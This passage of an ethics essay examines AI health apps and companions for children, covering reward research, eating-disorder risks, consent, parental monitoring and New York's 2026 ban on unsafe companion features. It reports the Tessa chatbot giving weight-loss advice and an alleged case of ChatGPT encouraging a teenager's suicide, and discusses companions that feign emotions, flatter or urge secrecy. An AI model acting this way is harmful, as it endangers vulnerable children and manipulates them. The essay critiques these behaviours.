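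The campers' waists shrank during the camp but were larger by the end of the summer than at the start, partly because of normal growth at this age. None of the campers' changes differed from the coding class's by a statistically significant amount, and families had joined whichever group fitted their schedules. The camp got children moving for about two hours a day, but there is no sign that the app kept them that active afterwards.

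Researchers can test for a lapse by measuring children again well after a programme ends. *Testing a multi-behavioral intervention to improve oral health behaviors* sets out a trial of this kind for 420 children having dental surgery. It will track their tooth-brushing and sugar intake until six months after the programme finishes. *Social Story Intervention for Training Expected Behaviors among Preschool Children* describes a longer trial of an older method, in which parents read illustrated stories about dental care to young children with special health care needs. Over 24 months, these children's dental habits improved more than those of children whose families received ordinary leaflets. An AI toothbrushing coach should have to work at least as well as the stories did.

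A lapse doesn't always mean a programme failed. If a reminder gets a boy to brush his teeth twice a day for a year, his teeth benefit that year even if he then stops. A lapse matters more when the programme leaves a child less willing to do what it encouraged than before it began.

### Rewards and a child's own motivation

In 1973, the psychologists Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, when the pens were available during free play, the children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had been surprised. The promise seems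 to have led the children to see drawing as a way to get a prize rather than something they did for enjoyment.

In 1999, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments on this effect. They found that expected, tangible rewards usually made people less likely to continue an activity by choice, and that this was more pronounced in children than in college students. Praise didn't have this effect. Judy Cameron and colleagues disputed how general the harm was. In their own analysis, rewards reduced motivation mainly for activities people already found interesting, and could increase it for dull ones.

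The disagreement matters less for health apps than it might seem, because both sides expect rewards to do the most damage where a child already enjoys the activity. Few children love going to bed or brushing their teeth, so a sticker has little enjoyment to spoil. A girl who swims because she loves the water could lose more enjoyment if an app starts giving her points for each length.

Rewards can also help start a habit. In an experiment in 40 American primary schools, George Loewenstein, Joseph Price and Kevin Volpp gave children a token worth 25 cents whenever they ate a serving of fruit or vegetables at lunch. Two months after the tokens stopped, consumption was 21% above its starting level in schools that had offered them for three weeks and 44% above it in those that had offered them for five. But most of the increase seen during the programme had gone.

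Half of the studies Jiang and colleagues reviewed used rewards or game-like features. To find out whether these had weakened children's own motivation, the researchers would have had to remove the points and see whether the children still chose to exercise, not just count how often they exercised while earning points.

### When a health prompt does harm

Prompts about food and weight carry a more serious risk. Some children are vulnerable to eating disorders, and an app usually can't tell which ones. If it praises a girl for eating less, it might record the first weeks of an eating disorder as good progress, because she would be meeting every goal, probably more reliably than the other children.

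In the Greek robot study, girls completed 89% of their missions and boys 72%. Triantafyllidis and colleagues suggest that the girls' rate was higher "possibly because of their higher interest in strategies to lose weight". They did not test that explanation, and missions such as eating more fish had no obvious connection to dieting. If they are right, the higher completion rate was a reason to check on the girls.

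Project EAT followed about 2,500 American adolescents for five years. Those who were dieting or using unhealthy methods to control their weight at the start were more likely to be overweight or to binge eat at the end. The dieters may already have been at greater risk, so the study doesn't prove that dieting caused these problems. But it suggests that prompting a child to diet is unlikely to help, even if the only goal is to control the child's weight.

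Some programmes that address weight avoid this harm. A 2019 review by Hiba Jebeile and colleagues found that professionally run obesity treatment tended to reduce children's symptoms of disordered eating. A dietitian who sees a child every month can notice that the child has become frightened of food and change the plan, but an app that receives only a list of meals may miss that fear.

Chatbots designed to improve body image can also help. Feng and colleagues found that they reduced distress about appearance and related negative thoughts about oneself by about a quarter of a standard deviation, mainly in young adults. But a good result for one version of a chatbot doesn't guarantee that the next is safe. A scripted version of Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, reduced concerns about weight and shape in a trial with 700 young women at risk. The company running Tessa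 later added generative AI. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States took the chatbot down after users said it had given them weight-loss advice. The association said it hadn't known about the addition of generative AI.

The summer version of ProudMe Tech had some protection against this. Its designers aimed to avoid weight-loss prescriptions, extreme diets and stigmatising language, and an automatic filter checked each message before a child saw it. The researchers read the messages only after the programme had ended. They found nothing unsafe, but a child would have seen any unsafe message weeks before they did.

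A filter also cannot reliably catch advice that suits one child but harms another. "Well done for skipping the biscuits" might be harmless to most children but dangerous to one who has begun to skip meals. A general health app for children should therefore avoid the subjects of weight and calories. It can instead suggest trying a new vegetable or helping to cook dinner.

### How much evidence is enough

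Reminding a child to brush her teeth doesn't require a randomised trial, because the benefit of brushing is well established, a reminder takes a few seconds, and a parent can soon see whether it helps. A prompt should have stronger evidence behind it if it puts more pressure on a child, continues for longer or is harder for her family to check. Shang and colleagues similarly conclude that a health nudge should be proportionate and serve a person's long-term welfare, but only one of the 23 papers they reviewed discussed the risk of harm, which suggests that the risk has received too little attention in the ethical debate.

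For a programme that sets daily goals, uses rewards or adapts its messages to a child, I would want at least one randomised trial in children of about the same age. The trial should compare the programme with something simple, such as a plain reminder or a leaflet for parents, and count the children who drop out. It should measure health or a behaviour closely tied to it, both during the programme and some months after the prompts stop. ProudMe Tech doesn't yet meet this standard. Greenlight Plus comes much closer, but only as a programme for parents.

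Showing that an app is safe requires far more children than showing that it is popular. Thirteen children completed the summer camp programme. If a prompt seriously harmed one child in five, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.8^13) that all 13 would escape harm, so even a risk that high could go unnoticed in a study of this size. Researchers would need about 3,000 children to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one child in 1,000. They would also have to look for it, for example by asking about anxiety and eating as well as steps and servings.

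No pilot study of a few dozen children can therefore justify prompts about weight, or a companion that makes children feel guilty.

Mia's reminder needs much less. Her father could keep it for a month, note when she falls asleep and how she feels in the morning, then turn it off for two weeks. If nothing changes, he can leave it off.

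## Consent, assent and parental oversight

Mia's father decided to try the reminder and can decide when to stop it. Mia has only tapped "OK" on the app's first screen, which may not count as agreement. An adult who installs a sleep app has chosen it, which answers many objections to what the app then does. Can a child give the same kind of permission, or can a parent give it for her?

### What valid consent requires

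Medical ethics usually sets three conditions for valid consent:

- **Competence:** the person can understand the decision and weigh it up.
- **Information:** the person knows what they are agreeing to.
- **Voluntariness:** the person is free to refuse.

Children can often make competent decisions about treatment and research earlier than the law assumes. In 1982, Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell asked people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 to make hypothetical treatment decisions. The 14-year-olds reasoned about as well as the adults. The nine-year-olds understood less but mostly chose the same sensible treatments. In 2014, Irma Hein and colleagues assessed young Dutch patients who were deciding whether to join a medical study. Those over about 11 were generally competent to decide. Both teams tested children who were thinking calmly about one decision. A child is unlikely to reason as well at nine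 in the evening in the middle of a game, so it is better for a parent to ask about the app at a calmer time, such as breakfast.

The table gives a rough idea of how far a child can meet each condition for a health companion.

| Age | Competence | Information | Voluntariness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Can choose a story or a voice, but can't judge months of prompting | Can learn that the toy is a machine | Very little |
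| 10 | Can weigh up a bedtime reminder, but probably not a year of confiding in a companion | Can follow a plain account of what the app does and who sees her answers | Depends on whether her parents would accept a no |
| 15 | Can usually decide about ordinary sleep, food and exercise | Can understand personalisation and the company's interests | Greater, though parents may control the phone |

Information is the easiest condition to improve. A ten-year-old can understand "The app tries different messages and remembers which ones get you to bed", and many adults agree to use apps knowing less than that. Voluntariness is harder to improve because a child depends on the person asking.

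### Assent, proxy consent and mature minors

When a child cannot give valid consent, doctors and researchers seek the child's own agreement, called assent, alongside a parent's legal permission. American rules on research with children say that merely failing to object is not assent, so Mia's tap on "OK" did not meet that standard.

The American Academy of Pediatrics advises doctors not to ask for a child's view unless they intend to take it seriously, and to tell the child if treatment will go ahead regardless. Mia's father could follow this advice by saying, "Bedtime is nine. Would you like the app to remind you, or shall I?" This tells Mia that he has decided the bedtime and gives her a real choice about the reminder.

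A parent's permission on a child's behalf is called proxy consent, though the name is slightly misleading. When an adult loses the capacity to decide, a relative can ask what she would have chosen, but a five-year-old has never had settled views about her health, so her parents have to judge what is good for her. Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025) point out in *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* that parents can observe and interpret a child's needs but lack the first-person knowledge that gives adult patients authority over their own treatment.

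Parents also have their own interests. The law article *Policing Children's Data* (2025) traces American parents' broad authority over children's data to child coverture, the legal fiction that parents fully represent their children because their interests are identical. As a result, parents can consent to a police search of a child's data even if the child objects. A bedtime app is much less serious, but Mia's interests still aren't identical to those of her father, who would like a quiet hour.

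Many legal systems let some children consent to their own medical treatment. In England and Wales this goes back to a 1985 House of Lords case, in which Victoria Gillick, a mother, unsuccessfully challenged official guidance allowing doctors to give contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without telling their parents. A child under 16 who understands a particular treatment well enough to decide about it is now called "Gillick competent", and other countries use the term "mature minor". Allen and colleagues give the usual age of consent to treatment as 16 in England, Wales and Scotland, generally 18 in the United States and 21 in Singapore. American states that recognise mature minors generally do so from about 14.

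In England and Wales, a competent child's right to decide about treatment is mainly a right to accept it. Parents or a court may still override her refusal if the treatment is in her best interests. That may be defensible when refusing could kill her, but it would be a poor model for a health app, where refusing usually does little harm.

Doctors assess a child's competence separately for each treatment. Nobody assesses a child before she downloads an AI companion, but families can also judge readiness one decision at a time. A 13-year-old may be ready to manage her own sleep reminders but not to start a diet.

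### Permission to collect data and permission to influence

Mia's father gave one formal permission, for the company to process her data. Smith and de Villiers-Botha argue that data protection laws, including those of the European Union and South Africa, focus on privacy and consent to data use, and so do too little to protect a child's autonomy.

Consent to collecting a child's data should be separate from consent to influencing the child. Consent covers only what a person has agreed to, and a patient who lets a nurse take blood has not agreed to whatever drug the results suggest. Similarly, a father may be happy for a company to store his daughter's bedtimes, but that doesn't allow it to remind her at ten to nine that she is afraid of being tired in front of her class. An app can also influence a child without collecting anything. If the company sent "I'll be sad if you stay up" to every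 child at nine o'clock, it would need no personal data, so a rule about data would not cover the message.

The phrase "to personalise your child's experience" blurs this distinction, because it describes a use of data without naming any goal or method. A proper permission to influence might read:

> The app may remind Mia about bedtime at 8.45 and 9.00 and give her true reasons. It may not mention feelings of its own or use anything she has confided. This permission ends in June.

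Her father could read that in half a minute, and Mia could understand most of it.

Bagattini (2025), in *Leave them kids alone*, reports a criticism by the legal scholars Pearce and Buck that British data law is vague about which children are competent to consent to data collection. Companies have to decide case by case, so some children may agree to things they don't understand, while others may be denied a say they should have had.

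### Four ways to set a goal

Permission to influence a child has to be for a specific goal, and someone has to choose that goal. The table compares four ways of deciding on Mia's nine o'clock bedtime.

| Who sets the goal | What Mia knows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | The goal and her reasons for it | An adult's check that the goal is safe |
| Mia and her father, openly | The goal, the method and whose idea it was | A fully free choice, since he has the last word |
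| Her father, secretly | Only that the companion keeps mentioning bedtime | Her assent, and any chance to object |
| The app, from her data | Possibly nothing | Anyone's permission, and anyone who has judged the goal |

A goal that Mia sets herself deserves the most respect, but it can still be unsafe. If a ten-year-old asks an app to help her limit herself to 800 calories a day, the app should refuse and encourage her to talk to an adult.

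When Mia and her father set the goal together, he can draw on his greater experience and she can tell him about her day. Zhao, in *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, uses the term "co-agency" for cases in which other people support someone's ability to act, and criticises designers for concentrating on children who act alone. But the goal isn't really shared if Mia's father has already decided on nine o'clock and keeps talking until she agrees. He could leave part of the rule undecided, such as the time on Fridays, and agree to review the rule in a month.

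Setting the goal secretly differs from asking a grandmother to "have a word" about bedtime, a long-accepted practice that a father might cite in his defence. The grandmother can refuse, or decide after talking to Mia that nine is too early, and Mia can ask her whether Dad put her up to it. A companion that follows hidden settings lacks this independence, though it may seem to have it. Parents usually keep such a goal secret because the child would object if she knew, which is a reason to hear her objection.

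An app that infers a child's goal from her behaviour can easily get it wrong. If Mia looks up the calories in an apple for her science homework, the app might infer that she wants to lose weight. Even an accurate record of her behaviour doesn't establish what she wants. The designers could have the app ask instead: "You were up past ten three times this week. Do you want to change that?" Mia and her father could then set a goal or leave things as they are.

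### What a parent can delegate

Mia's father can have an app deliver a reminder he has approved. Can he also authorise the app to do something that would be wrong if he did it himself?

It seems obvious that a father can't authorise a company to do what he may not do himself, because nobody can hand over a permission they don't have. If he may not invent a statistic about other children's bedtimes, he may not pay a company to invent one. Surgery is an apparent counterexample, since a father may authorise a surgeon to remove his daughter's appendix even though it would be terrible for him to do it himself.

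The difference lies in why the act would be wrong. The father should not operate because he lacks a surgeon's skill, and that objection disappears when a surgeon operates instead. A parent can therefore authorise an act he should not perform himself if the objection is specific to him. For example, a 13-year-old might be mortified if her father questioned her about her periods, but he could properly give her an app that answers her questions. An invented statistic is wrong because it deceives Mia, and it deceives her just as much when it comes from a tablet.

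Some things a parent may do also become wrong when he delegates them. Mia's father can truthfully tell her that he is disappointed, but he cannot authorise an AI companion to act disappointed on his behalf. At most, it can pass on a message such as "Your dad says he was disappointed about last night", though it would be better for him to tell her himself.

### "She will thank us for it"

Parents who cannot get a child's consent now often expect to get it later. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in a passage quoted by Chwang, describes parental paternalism as "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that the restrictions were wise. Rosemary Carter developed the idea of later consent in 1977, and Chwang defends a version of it.

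If Mia's father is wagering that she will later agree with him, he has to act tonight and won't know for ten years whether he has won. If she never agrees, either he wronged her without knowing it, or her agreement was not what justified him. Most people would say that a father who made his daughter brush her teeth was right even if she grew up to resent it. That suggests the benefit to her justified him, and her later agreement would only have been evidence of that benefit.

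An adult's thanks for how she was influenced as a child may also be poor evidence that the influence was justified, because the influence itself can produce them. Archard's warning about this applies especially to software that adapts to one child over many years. The woman in Smith and de Villiers-Botha's example, who grew up in an isolated cult, might thank her parents warmly. If later approval were enough to justify an influence, the most thorough indoctrination would be the easiest to justify.

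This objection can go too far, since all upbringing shapes the adult who later judges it. But some kinds of approval are more trustworthy than others, and three questions help to tell them apart:

- **Does she know what happened?** At twenty, Mia may be glad that she slept well. She might feel differently after reading 200 messages in which the companion said it would be sad.
- **Has she known other ways of living?** Approval means more from someone who has had friends with different rules.
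- **Would her reasons convince someone with a different upbringing?** "I have no fillings" would impress almost anyone. "I feel worthless if I miss my step target" would convince only someone who already cared about step targets.

She may also approve of the goal but reject the method, as many adults do when they remember how their parents taught them table manners.

Even genuine gratitude later in life cannot serve as consent for a product with many users. If 80 of 100 children grow up grateful for an app and 20 resent it, the 80 cannot consent for the 20, and the company will probably feature only the grateful ones in its advertisements. It is more useful for parents to ask beforehand whether their child would later approve of how the app is set up. A parent who would be embarrassed for their child to read the app's settings at eighteen should change them.

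### Whether parents should read the conversations

A father who authorises an AI companion for his daughter Mia has to know what it says to her, but the record he would read also contains what she has told it. By the time she is fifteen, that may include questions about sex, her body or her moods that she would never ask him.

The philosopher Kay Mathiesen argued against parental monitoring in 2013, when the worry was about websites and messages. According to Bagattini, Mathiesen argues that children have a right to informational privacy from their own parents, because it respects the capacities they have now and helps them develop autonomy and relationships based on trust. When a child knows that her father reads everything, she has no need to decide what to tell him and he has no need to trust her. The right is *pro tanto*, which means that a serious enough reason can outweigh it, but a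 general feeling that the internet is dangerous is not enough.

Some evidence supports Mathiesen. In 2000, the psychologists Margaret Kerr and Håkan Stattin reported that parents of Swedish 14-year-olds knew what their children were doing mainly because the children told them, and much less because the parents checked. *Children's critical evaluation of parental mediation*, based on interviews in nine countries, found that children come to expect some independence and personal space as they mature, and that fear of losing a parent's trust can stop them confiding. In a 2002 survey, Diane Reddy and colleagues asked girls under 18 at family planning clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents that they wanted contraceptives. 59% said they would stop using some or all of its sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for infections. They might not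 all have done so, but even a fraction of them doing so would be a serious harm.

One reply is that children's views should inform adults' decisions without settling them, which the philosopher Harry Brighouse calls a "consultative" voice. Mia's dislike of monitoring would then count, but her father would make the final judgement about her welfare. Bagattini thinks this gives adults too much unchecked power, but also that views like Mathiesen's can leave children alone with products built to exploit their impulsiveness.

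Bagattini's own answer draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree when someone has arbitrary power over them, even if that person never uses it. On this view, a parent can monitor a child without dominating her if the child knows about the monitoring and can challenge it, and if the parent has a good and proportionate reason. Secret monitoring fails this test because the child can't object to something she doesn't know about. *Privacy for Children* reaches a similar compromise in law, where a child has a right to privacy from her parents that depends on her age and evolving capacities.

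Openness is necessary but not enough. If a father tells his fifteen-year-old daughter that he will read every word she writes, he is being open, but she may stop asking about anything that matters. Bagattini admits that children cannot challenge power as adult citizens do, and that giving them a feedback form would be tokenism. At home, a real challenge might mean that the daughter can ask her father to stop reading and that he has to give her a reason if he won't.

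Companions also differ from the messages that Mathiesen had in mind. When Mia writes to a friend, her father has to trust another child, but a companion's replies come from a company's product, and the company has no claim to privacy from its users' parents. A partial solution would therefore be to let parents see the app's goals and settings and every prompt it initiates, while keeping the conversations that the child starts private. Hiding only the child's side of those conversations wouldn't be enough, because a reply such as "Lots of girls worry when their period is late" would reveal the question.

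Parents of a five-year-old should be able to see everything the child does with the AI. Parents of a ten-year-old could look at conversations with the child beside them. By fifteen, conversations should be private by default, with an exception for serious danger that the teenager knows about from the start. Any parental controls that the law requires could work this way.

Parents cannot do all the checking, and a father who reads transcripts every night is doing the company's quality control. In *Rethinking Youth Privacy*, Citron and Waldman (2025) want lawmakers to place responsibility on the companies that collect young people's data, and parents to act more as their children's partners.

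### When a companion should alert a parent

Alerts offer parents a compromise between reading all of a child's conversations with an AI and reading none of them. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked American parents and experts in developmental psychology when they would want an alert. In the main study, eight parents and 13 experts each read excerpts from Character.AI conversations donated by 11 people aged 13 to 21, and explained what worried them.

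Parents tended to rate a conversation as high risk after one mention of suicide or one flirtatious exchange, while experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence on the companion. Many parents wanted to be told about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters, and one wanted to hear about even the most minor conversation. Experts generally wanted to involve parents only in a crisis and otherwise to point the young person to help. One expert predicted that teenagers would abandon a platform that showed their parents everything.

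The contrast is not clear-cut. Yu and colleagues counted people who were both parents and experts as experts, a relevant degree could qualify someone as an expert, and four of the 13 finished only part of the study. They also didn't ask the teenagers whose privacy was at stake. Still, the two ways of judging risk are worth distinguishing, because each suits different dangers. A clear statement that a child plans to kill herself tonight calls for immediate action. One skipped lunch means very little, but skipping it every day for two weeks might mean a great deal.

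Broad alerts also produce many false alarms. Suppose 10,000 teenagers use a companion and 50 of them are in serious danger in a given week. A detector that catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 2% of the others would send 45 correct alerts and 199 mistaken ones. More than four in five alerts would be wrong, and each mistaken one would give a parent private information about a child who was safe. Parents might also start to ignore the alerts.

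Both groups agreed that an alert should include context and advice on how to talk to the child, which seems sensible at any threshold. A parent who is told only "Your daughter mentioned self-harm" is likely to be frightened and interrogate her. An alert could also go first to someone other than the parent, since the parent may be a danger to the child.

### What adolescents want from health AI

In *From Efficiency to Meaning*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) held seven online workshops with 23 Americans aged 14 to 17. The participants imagined that their mother had just learned she had coeliac disease, a lifelong condition in which gluten damages the gut. They asked ChatGPT questions about it, designed an AI system to help her in 2035, and then drew a storyboard about having similar symptoms themselves.

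Their ideal system would offer several next steps and let them choose, stay out of the way until someone needed it, and send them to a doctor for a diagnosis. Several wanted it to help them work out how to raise a worry with a trusted adult. Others saw no use for AI at that point, because they would just talk to their mother.

The adolescents disagreed about emotional support. Most found clear information reassuring, but some also wanted the system to comfort them directly, while others found it unsettling when a machine acted human. This is a reason to let adolescents choose the style themselves, especially since parents in the study by Kim and colleagues were less keen than their children on a chatbot that speaks as a caring friend.

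Most participants in Lee and colleagues' study liked the idea of sharing health data within the family, but this may not weaken the case for privacy much. Much of the data in the scenarios was their mother's, and they wanted it so that they could cook for her or collect her if she fell ill. The scenarios also involved coeliac disease, which is not very embarrassing. A boy who would happily share a gluten alert might feel differently about sharing his weight or a sexually transmitted infection. The participants may also have been unusually comfortable with healthcare and computing, since they were recruited from summer programmes on subjects such as healthcare careers and computer science.

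### When a child has already said no

Adolescents who want to be offered options also need to be able to refuse them. Allen and colleagues consider this problem in hospitals, where a language model could explain treatments to children and their parents. In their hypothetical case, 11-year-old Emily has a curved spine. Her father favours surgery, her mother prefers to continue with a brace, and Emily is afraid of having to give up gymnastics. She goes quiet in front of doctors, but at home she can ask the system whether she will be able to carry her school bag. It helps her write questions for the surgeon, and her parents can explore their own concerns separately.

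Allen and colleagues propose rules that depend on the patient's age and competence. A parent has to authorise access for a patient under 16, but a Gillick-competent patient can decide whether to involve her parents in the conversations. From 16, patients consent for themselves and decide whether their parents may use the system. If a younger child asks the system to keep something from her parents, it should alert the medical team and suggest that she talk to her paediatrician. The system should begin by telling patients of every age that the doctors can read the conversation. A health companion used at home has no medical team behind it, so its designers cannot adopt these rules unchanged.

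Their most useful point for health apps is about timing. Giving Emily reasons while she is deciding is persuasion. If a competent young person has understood the treatment and refused it, continued prompting is different, because software can keep it up indefinitely and wear her down. Allen and colleagues say this would probably be coercion. They define coercion as involving threats or force, so "pressure" seems the better word, but their rule is a good one. An app should accept an informed refusal and raise the matter again only if the young person asks or something important changes.

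The paper makes an ethical argument and does not test such a system on children. It cites studies in which other interactive tools helped children and parents understand clinical trials, but better understanding doesn't guarantee a freer choice. Emily could understand her operation perfectly and still agree to it because she was tired of her parents' arguments.

### A fifteen-year-old who does not want to lose weight

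Leo is fifteen. His mother thinks he is too heavy and wants him to lose ten kilograms, but he doesn't want to. He already talks to an AI health companion about sleep and football, and its parental settings let her add a weight goal without telling him.

Leo's mother should not use that setting. Leo is old enough to understand what losing weight would involve, and he has said no. If the companion began to praise smaller meals, it would be working against his decision while he still thought of the companion as his. He might also discover the setting, which would give him reason to distrust both his mother and any good advice the companion had given him.

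Telling him about the goal would remove the deception but not the disagreement. His mother could then say that she is worried, explain why, and ask what he thinks. She might learn that he stopped swimming because boys in the changing room made fun of him, which he has told only the companion. She could have found this out sooner by reading his conversations, but then he might not have told the companion either. The companion could do more good by helping him decide how to tell her, as some of the adolescents in the workshops wanted.

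Leo's mother also needs to find out whether he has a medical problem, which neither she nor the app can judge by looking at him. If a doctor finds nothing wrong, Leo's refusal should rule out a weight goal. His mother can still cook differently for the whole family and pay for a sport he likes. She doesn't need his consent to stop buying fizzy drinks, since she does the shopping, but she shouldn't pretend that the shop had run out.

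Now suppose the doctor finds that Leo's blood sugar is high enough to put him at risk of diabetes. The case for intervening becomes much stronger, and Leo didn't know about this result when he refused. The doctor should explain it to him, preferably with some time alone, and offer more than one way to lower his blood sugar. An app could answer his questions afterwards and remind him about exercise if he chose that option. If he still refused, his mother and the doctor could keep discussing it with him and test his blood again in three months. Diabetes is serious, but it develops gradually, so they have time to persuade him honestly. Secretly using the companion to influence him would probably fail anyway, because Leo is the one who has to eat differently at school.

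The answer would change again if Leo himself wanted to lose weight and was living on one meal a day. His mother would then be right to override him and get medical help at once, even though the goal was his own. The companion should have stopped helping him lose weight and, if he was in serious danger, alerted an adult, as it had told him from the start it would.

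## Where laws and company rules draw the line

Leo's mother would be wrong to give his companion a secret weight goal. Whether the company that offered her the setting would also break the law depends on where Leo lives, because lawmakers disagree about what makes this kind of influence wrong. New York bans particular methods, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings. The European Union's ban applies only if the influence causes significant harm or is likely to. Britain's rule on nudging children depends mostly on the purpose of the nudge. A companion that says "I'll be sad if you stay up" will therefore be illegal in New York from January, but it may well be lawful in Paris and London.

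### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B on 28 October 2026. It bars companies from offering any of twelve "unsafe AI companion features" to users they know are under 18 or whose age they haven't checked. *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), the signed text, lists features that can make a chatbot seem like a friend, such as claiming human emotions, flattering the user and bringing up personal matters from earlier conversations. It also lists outputs that hardly anyone would defend, including sexual material and the promotion of suicide or disordered eating.

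Despite the word "companion", the law applies to nearly any generative AI chatbot that keeps up an adaptive conversation, including homework helpers as well as products sold as friends.

As introduced by Senator Kristen Gonzalez in January, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" and let injured users sue. Legislators removed both provisions but made other parts stricter. The final version bans all flattery, while the January version banned it only when a chatbot put it above the user's safety. The final version also bans personal opinions and emotional appeals even when a child asks for them, and adds authority figures to the roles a chatbot may not claim.

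Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Courts can impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If a companion told 1,000 children that it would be sad, and each message counted as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $25 million.

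The signed text sets a starting date of 1 January 2027. This could still change because New York governors can alter bills through chapter amendments, as MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) notes. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave the date as 1 June.

### Mia's companion under the New York law

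Suppose Mia lives in Brooklyn, her companion runs on a language model, and the company knows she is ten because her father entered her age. For each restriction, the table pairs a message it would stop with a similar one that might help her. No court has interpreted the law yet, so the last column is an interpretation of its wording.

| Restriction | Message it would stop | Similar but helpful message | Is the helpful one lawful? |
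|---|---|---|---|
| Authority and professional roles | "I'm your sleep coach, and I say it's bedtime" | "Your dad has set bedtime for nine" | Yes |
| Claimed emotions and emotional appeals | "I'll be sad if you stay up" | "You'll be less tired at school tomorrow" | Yes |
| Flattery | "You're the cleverest girl I know" | "You stopped on time tonight" | Probably |
| Unprompted questions about feelings | "Are you lonely tonight?" | "How did you feel at school today?" | Probably not |
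| Personal or health information from earlier | A fear she confided on Monday, repeated on Thursday | "You said yesterday that you wanted to be wide awake for school" | Probably not |
| Encouraging secrecy | "Don't tell your dad we talked about this" | "You could ask your dad about that" | Yes |

The sad message breaks the law in at least two ways, by claiming a human emotion and by using that emotion to persuade. The restriction also covers fictional characters who are alive or have feelings, so it applies even if Mia knows the companion is pretending. A toy dragon that whimpers about its dirty teeth would be illegal if a language model wrote its lines, but not if it only played recordings, because the law applies to generative AI. An app that picks among three messages written by a person might fall outside the law for the same reason, although it could make Mia feel just as guilty.

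The restriction on authority roles does little damage to an app that already tells Mia whose rule she is following.

The term "flattery" is harder to apply because the law doesn't define it. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American non-profit, in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be encouragement or flattery. A company should probably avoid the sentence anyway, because by saying it is proud, the chatbot claims a human emotion. Telling Mia that she stopped on time seems safer, since it reports what she did.

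The limit on old information would change Mia's app the most. A chatbot may not use what a user told it about her health, well-being or personal matters if she said it more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. If Mia says at half past seven in the morning that she wants to be less tired at school, the app can't mention this at a quarter to nine that evening, more than thirteen hours later. Even if she says it at five in the afternoon and then closes the app, it might not be able to mention it that evening, because the law doesn't define "session" and her next conversation could count as a new one.

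This rule would rightly stop the companion from using her fear from Monday to influence her on Thursday. But it would also stop the reminder of her own goal, which came out best of the seven bedtime messages on nearly every account of manipulation. If her bedtimes count as health information the app acquired from her, the app could not threaten to end her twelve-night streak or even mention that she had gone to bed early on twelve of the last thirteen nights.

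The wording covers only information "acquired from the user", so a goal that Mia's father types into a settings page may remain usable for months, while one that Mia sets herself expires the same day. A law meant to protect children should not make it easier for an app to keep their parents' goals for them than their own.

The law is aimed at chatbots that imitate relationships, so its list of twelve categories would miss some other kinds of manipulation. A reminder every two minutes doesn't clearly fit any category. Neither does an invented statistic about other children's bedtimes, because the existing ban on deception covers only whether the chatbot is a machine without feelings. However, the attorney general can add other deceptive features by regulation, and New York's general consumer law already forbids deceptive business practices.

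Mia's father can't permit any of the banned features on her behalf, because the law makes no exception for parental consent and voids any contract term that waives a company's liability. He can't authorise the sad companion, but he also can't let the app remember what Mia has told it about her Thursday swimming lesson.

### Whether a health coach could qualify for an exemption

The law exempts chatbots that a company offers solely for customer service, for its own internal use, or for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance". A chatbot in the last category must also be unable to respond on other topics. None of the exemptions mentions health, coaching or education.

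A sleep coach that could discuss only sleep might meet the condition about topics, but it would be hard to call bedtime reminders technical assistance. Mia's companion, which also tells stories and talks about school, would clearly fail. Even a hospital's chatbot seems to need an exemption that doesn't exist. If Emily, the 11-year-old with a curved spine, told such a chatbot on Monday that she was afraid of giving up gymnastics, it apparently couldn't use this on Thursday to help her write questions for her surgeon.

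In the Future of Privacy Forum's most worrying example, which Brinsa also reports, a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The law may forbid the chatbot from using what the child said the day before. The chatbot could still tell any child who asks about the ingredients that the bar contains peanuts, but a child who forgot to ask would miss a useful warning.

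A health coach could still give reminders and reasons, answer questions and encourage children to talk to adults. It could comment on the vegetables a child recorded at dinner, but perhaps not compare them with last week's. Excluding such comparisons would rule out much of the feedback that health apps rely on, although the evidence that this feedback improves children's health is weak.

### The dispute over the law

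Supporters argue that chatbots gain influence over children by seeming to care about them. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, a fact sheet on the original bill, says that emotional mirroring and constant validation and availability encourage children to become attached quickly. A child may start with homework and move on to personal problems, and by then the chatbot's replies seem like advice from a trusted friend. The law therefore covers general chatbots, and its supporters wanted to ban the features instead of responding to harmful conversations one by one.

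In support of the bill, its State Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, cited the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide and whose parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) reports that more than 300 mental health practitioners in New York endorsed it.

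These arguments support some restrictions better than others. The allegations about suicide are a strong reason to ban chatbots from encouraging self-harm, but they don't show that it is dangerous for a chatbot to remember a child's swimming lesson. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the survey supporters often cite measures how many teenagers use AI companions, not how the companions affect them. The experiment by Kim and colleagues found that caring language made adolescents feel closer to a chatbot, which supports part of the case, but it didn't test whether this closeness harmed them.

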